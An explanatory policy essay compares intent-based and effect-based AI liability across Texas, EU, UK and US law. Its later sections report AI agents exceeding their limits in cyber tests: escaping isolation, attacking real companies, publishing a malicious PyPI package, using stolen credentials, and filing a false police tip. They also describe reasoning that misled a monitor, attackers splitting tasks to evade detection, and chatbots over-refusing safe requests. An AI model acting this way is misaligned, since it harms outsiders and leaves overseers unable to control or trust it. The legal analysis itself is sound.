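The Texas act of 2025, HB 149, replaced the impact assessments of the earlier HB 1709 with what Baker Botts' *Texas Enacts Responsible AI Governance Act* calls "an intent-based liability framework". The main prohibitions, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, have been in force since 1 January 2026. They use several versions of intent:

| Who must comply | Forbidden conduct | Mental element |
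|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Developing or deploying AI to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | "Intentionally aims to" |
| Anyone | Developing or deploying AI to discriminate unlawfully | "Intent"; unequal results alone do not prove it |
| Anyone | Developing or deploying AI to infringe constitutional rights | "Sole intent" |
| Anyone | Developing or distributing AI to make child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | "Sole intent" |
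| Anyone | Developing or distributing a chatbot that has sexual conversations while posing as a child | "Intentionally" |
| Government bodies | Social scoring that leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment | "Intent" to calculate a score |

"Sole intent" is the weakest of these standards. An app that undresses people in photographs might also change backgrounds and remove blemishes, so its developer could argue that undressing people was not the sole intent. A court might dismiss the extra functions as a pretence, particularly if the advertisements mention only undressing. But it could not dismiss the thousands of real uses of a general image model that way, even if the developer knew what some customers were making.

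The clause on discrimination has a similar effect. If software rejects qualified women far more often than equally qualified men, the attorney general can use that as evidence of intent but needs something more, such as an email or a deliberate choice of training data. This protects employers who didn't know about the bias as well as those who suspected it and chose not to check.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. After receiving a complaint through his website, he may demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, known limitations and safeguards, and other documents he reasonably needs. A court could infer intent from these records. Before suing, he must give the company written notice and wait 60 days. He cannot sue if the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed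 and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot. A continuing violation can bring up to $40,000 a day.

Two of the defences are unusually generous. A defendant isn't liable if someone else uses its system in a way the chapter prohibits. It also isn't liable if it discovers a violation through its own testing. This second defence removes the incentive to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't require the defendant to fix what it finds.

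Governor Greg Abbott signed Capriglione's bill on 22 June 2025 and warned that federal law might later stop states from enforcing AI rules. No court appears to have interpreted the "sole intent" clauses yet. The 60-day wait made a judgment in the first year unlikely.

### "The objective, or the effect"

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act depends less on proving intent. Two of its original bans, which have applied since February 2025, cover systems that manipulate people and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. Both require only that such a system have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

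A companion chatbot might encourage a depressed teenager to hurt himself because its developer trained it to agree with users and keep them talking. The Texas attorney general would have to show that the company intended to encourage self-harm, though it probably intended only to prolong conversations. In the EU, showing the chatbot's harmful effect could be enough.

The European ban on manipulation still depends partly on purpose, because it covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't use the word "purposefully" and would suit the teenager's case better. But regulators would still have to show that the chatbot changed what he did, which can be as hard to prove as intent.

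### Sexual images made without consent

Legislators have moved away from requiring proof of intent to harm in laws on sexual images. England's 2015 law on sharing private sexual photographs required proof that the person who shared them meant to cause distress. Someone who did it for money or to amuse his friends could escape conviction, and the law did not cover ordinary photographs altered to look sexual. Under the offence that replaced it in January 2024, prosecutors have to show that the defendant intentionally shared the image without consent and had no reasonable belief in consent, but they don't have to show why he shared it.

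The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish a fake intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, if the person publishing it intends harm or it causes harm. Either intent or effect is enough, as in the EU's Article 5. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

These laws apply to users and to the sites where images appear. Other laws deal with the tool:

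| What the law targets | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or sharing the image | Publishing is a federal crime since May 2025 | Sharing is a crime since January 2024; making or requesting one since February 2026 | Member states must make sharing a crime by June 2027 |
| Supplying a tool made for it | No general federal ban; the Texas rule applies since January 2026 | The government announced a ban in December 2025 | Ban applies since 2 December 2026 |
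| Failing to prevent it on a general image model | No general federal duty | Duties on many online platforms, but not on every image model | Ban applies since 2 December 2026 |

In its comments on Spain's proposal for the European ban, Belgium wanted "adequate ex-ante protection", meaning protection before harm occurs (comments collected by the Council of the EU, 2026). Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 7 May (IDPC, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). The operative text has separate tests for the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

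A supplier whose system is not intended to make such images breaks the rule only if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, people can get them without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An organisation using the system breaks the rule only if its purpose is to make such images. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes accidental generation by users and does not prevent developers from building the underlying ability to generate images.

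Of the three photo editor companies, only the one with a good filter complies, and the regulator needn't prove what the other two knew. Under the preamble, safeguards such as filters and refusal training should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A company can't be certain in advance how much reduction is sufficient, but it has a much clearer idea of what to do than under a rule about intent.

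The EU's ban on use doesn't cover a man who makes fake nudes of a colleague at home for himself, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. That leaves him to national criminal law, and the EU's 2024 directive doesn't require member states to punish him unless he shares the images publicly. Britain's new offence covers him even if he shows them to nobody.

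### Which law reached the Grok images

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Within days, people were using it to make sexual images of real women and girls, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, was investigating X under the country's online safety law. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

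The Texas ban on tools was already in force, but it required "sole intent", which almost certainly excluded Grok because it had many other uses. American and British laws against sharing such images applied to individual users, each of whom prosecutors would have had to identify. Britain's offence of making an image came into force in February, the American removal duty in May and the EU's ban on unsafe tools in December.

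The product changed for all its users at the same time, within about three weeks and without a court order. Public anger, the two national blocks and the regulators' powers over platforms probably all contributed, and nobody can say which mattered most. The European rule that best fitted the problem came eleven months late, but it should allow regulators to act against the next such tool without proving what its maker intended.

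Older laws can also work against tools made for this one purpose. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites under California's unfair competition law. By June 2025, ten were offline or no longer available in California. The sites' advertising left little doubt about their purpose, but identifying the operators, some of whom were abroad, took months.

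### Harm that no person intended

Between July and October 2026, AI developers and a government institute disclosed that agents had taken unauthorized actions on real systems. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped an isolated test through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs.

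In each of Anthropic's tests, the model was instructed to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

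Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that most concerned Anthropic. It published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installed new packages. The model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems.

The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had also taken unsanctioned actions in tests where the institute had deliberately turned on internet access. These actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Schwab and colleagues give the institute's total as nineteen events across ten runs.

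The October cases were less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and getting around limits on access to data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip.

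### Who could be liable

Under a purpose standard, probably nobody would be liable. The main US hacking statute applies when a person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and nothing in these accounts suggests that any employee wanted the models to enter those companies' systems. American courts can attribute an employee's intent to a company, but an AI model is neither an employee nor a legal person. Laws against false police reports also usually require someone to know that the report is false.

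Anthropic's September assessment found "recklessness" in its models, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. In criminal law, recklessness means that a person consciously disregarded a risk. Anthropic's staff didn't know about the internet connection, which is a good defence, although the company had described milder forms of this behaviour before. The British institute knew that its tests were connected, but a prosecutor would still have to show that its staff were aware of a substantial risk of attacks on outsiders, and that the value of the testing did not justify the risk. Anyone who repeated such a test after July without new precautions would have a much weaker defence.

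Negligence fits better. American judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Suppose checking every test environment for internet access costs $50,000, and skipping the check creates a 2% chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so skipping the check is negligent by this test. Anthropic listed precautions that might have helped, including checking all connections in advance and monitoring the tests as they ran. But American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, so even a careless tester might not have to pay.

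Under strict liability, the tester would pay for the damage no matter how careful it had been. Few existing laws would impose that here. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They compensate individuals rather than companies, and they wouldn't cover a model that its developer was still testing. American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but no settled rule treats AI testing as one.

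Even strict liability does not work for the false tip, because the tip caused no measurable loss to compensate. A use rule could cover it, for example by forbidding anyone to let an AI agent submit reports to the police without a person's approval. The regulator would need to prove only that the agent sent the report and that nobody had approved it.

Each of these rules also depends on someone noticing a violation. In July, Anthropic disclosed incidents dating back to April. Neither of the two victims it had contacted by then had detected the intrusion. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January. A duty to keep and review test records would have helped more than a heavier penalty.

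### What a model's stated reasons prove

AI agents often write out their reasoning as they work, but this may not give investigators the record of intent that they lack for people. In July Anthropic relied on such reasoning when it explained that its models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it partly withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed".

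Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the PyPI run and changed the evidence it saw. With clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown single pieces of the original evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

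Investigators can rerun a model's decision with different facts, which no court can do with a human defendant's, so in this respect a model's conduct is easier to investigate than a person's. But rerunning the decision shows how the model tends to act, and the law still requires a person who knew about that tendency. The model's stated reasons can mislead automatic monitors too. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident because the text led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

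### Judging a customer's intent

AI companies also have to judge their customers' intent, usually from a conversation alone. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. The attackers claimed to work for a security company and divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic detected the pattern and closed the accounts, but only after the attacks had begun.

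In a later threat report covering cases up to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) adds that AI helps attackers at every stage of an operation, not only in writing the code that exploits a flaw. Many of those stages involve ordinary work, so a company that judges one request at a time will miss a good deal of misuse, some of which a long record of each customer would reveal.

Chatbots also often refuse safe requests. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues tested chatbots on 250 safe questions, some of which merely sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. Newer models do better on such obvious cases, but the difficult ones remain. According to WDBO, Anthropic now restricts a wide range of biology questions with both good and bad uses on its more recent models, because it can no longer be sure that those models would give little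 help with dangerous research. These restrictions will cause the models to refuse some biologists.

Even an accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people when criminals are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of them from criminals. A filter that catches 90% of the criminal requests and wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000 would flag nine criminal requests and about 1,000 honest ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests would be criminal. That may be acceptable if the service checks flagged requests again, but not if it reports them straight to the police.

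In June 2025 OpenAI closed a user's account over violent content. Its staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A lower threshold might have led to a warning, but it would also have sent the police the private conversations of many people who were writing fiction, or who were angry and would never have hurt anyone.

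Scanning for child abuse images has already shown how much harm such a mistake can do. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged them, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account, and he lost years of emails and photographs.

In the EU, messaging services need an exception from privacy law to scan for child sexual abuse material. The *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) provides one, limited to combating child sexual abuse online. Looking for criminal intent in conversations with an AI model would be more intrusive, because software can compare a known abuse image with a list but has to interpret what a person writes. People also tell chatbots about their health,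 marriages and legal troubles.

Ball notes that monitoring open-weight models is often infeasible. The lack of monitoring protects a patient asking about an illness and a criminal planning a fraud equally.
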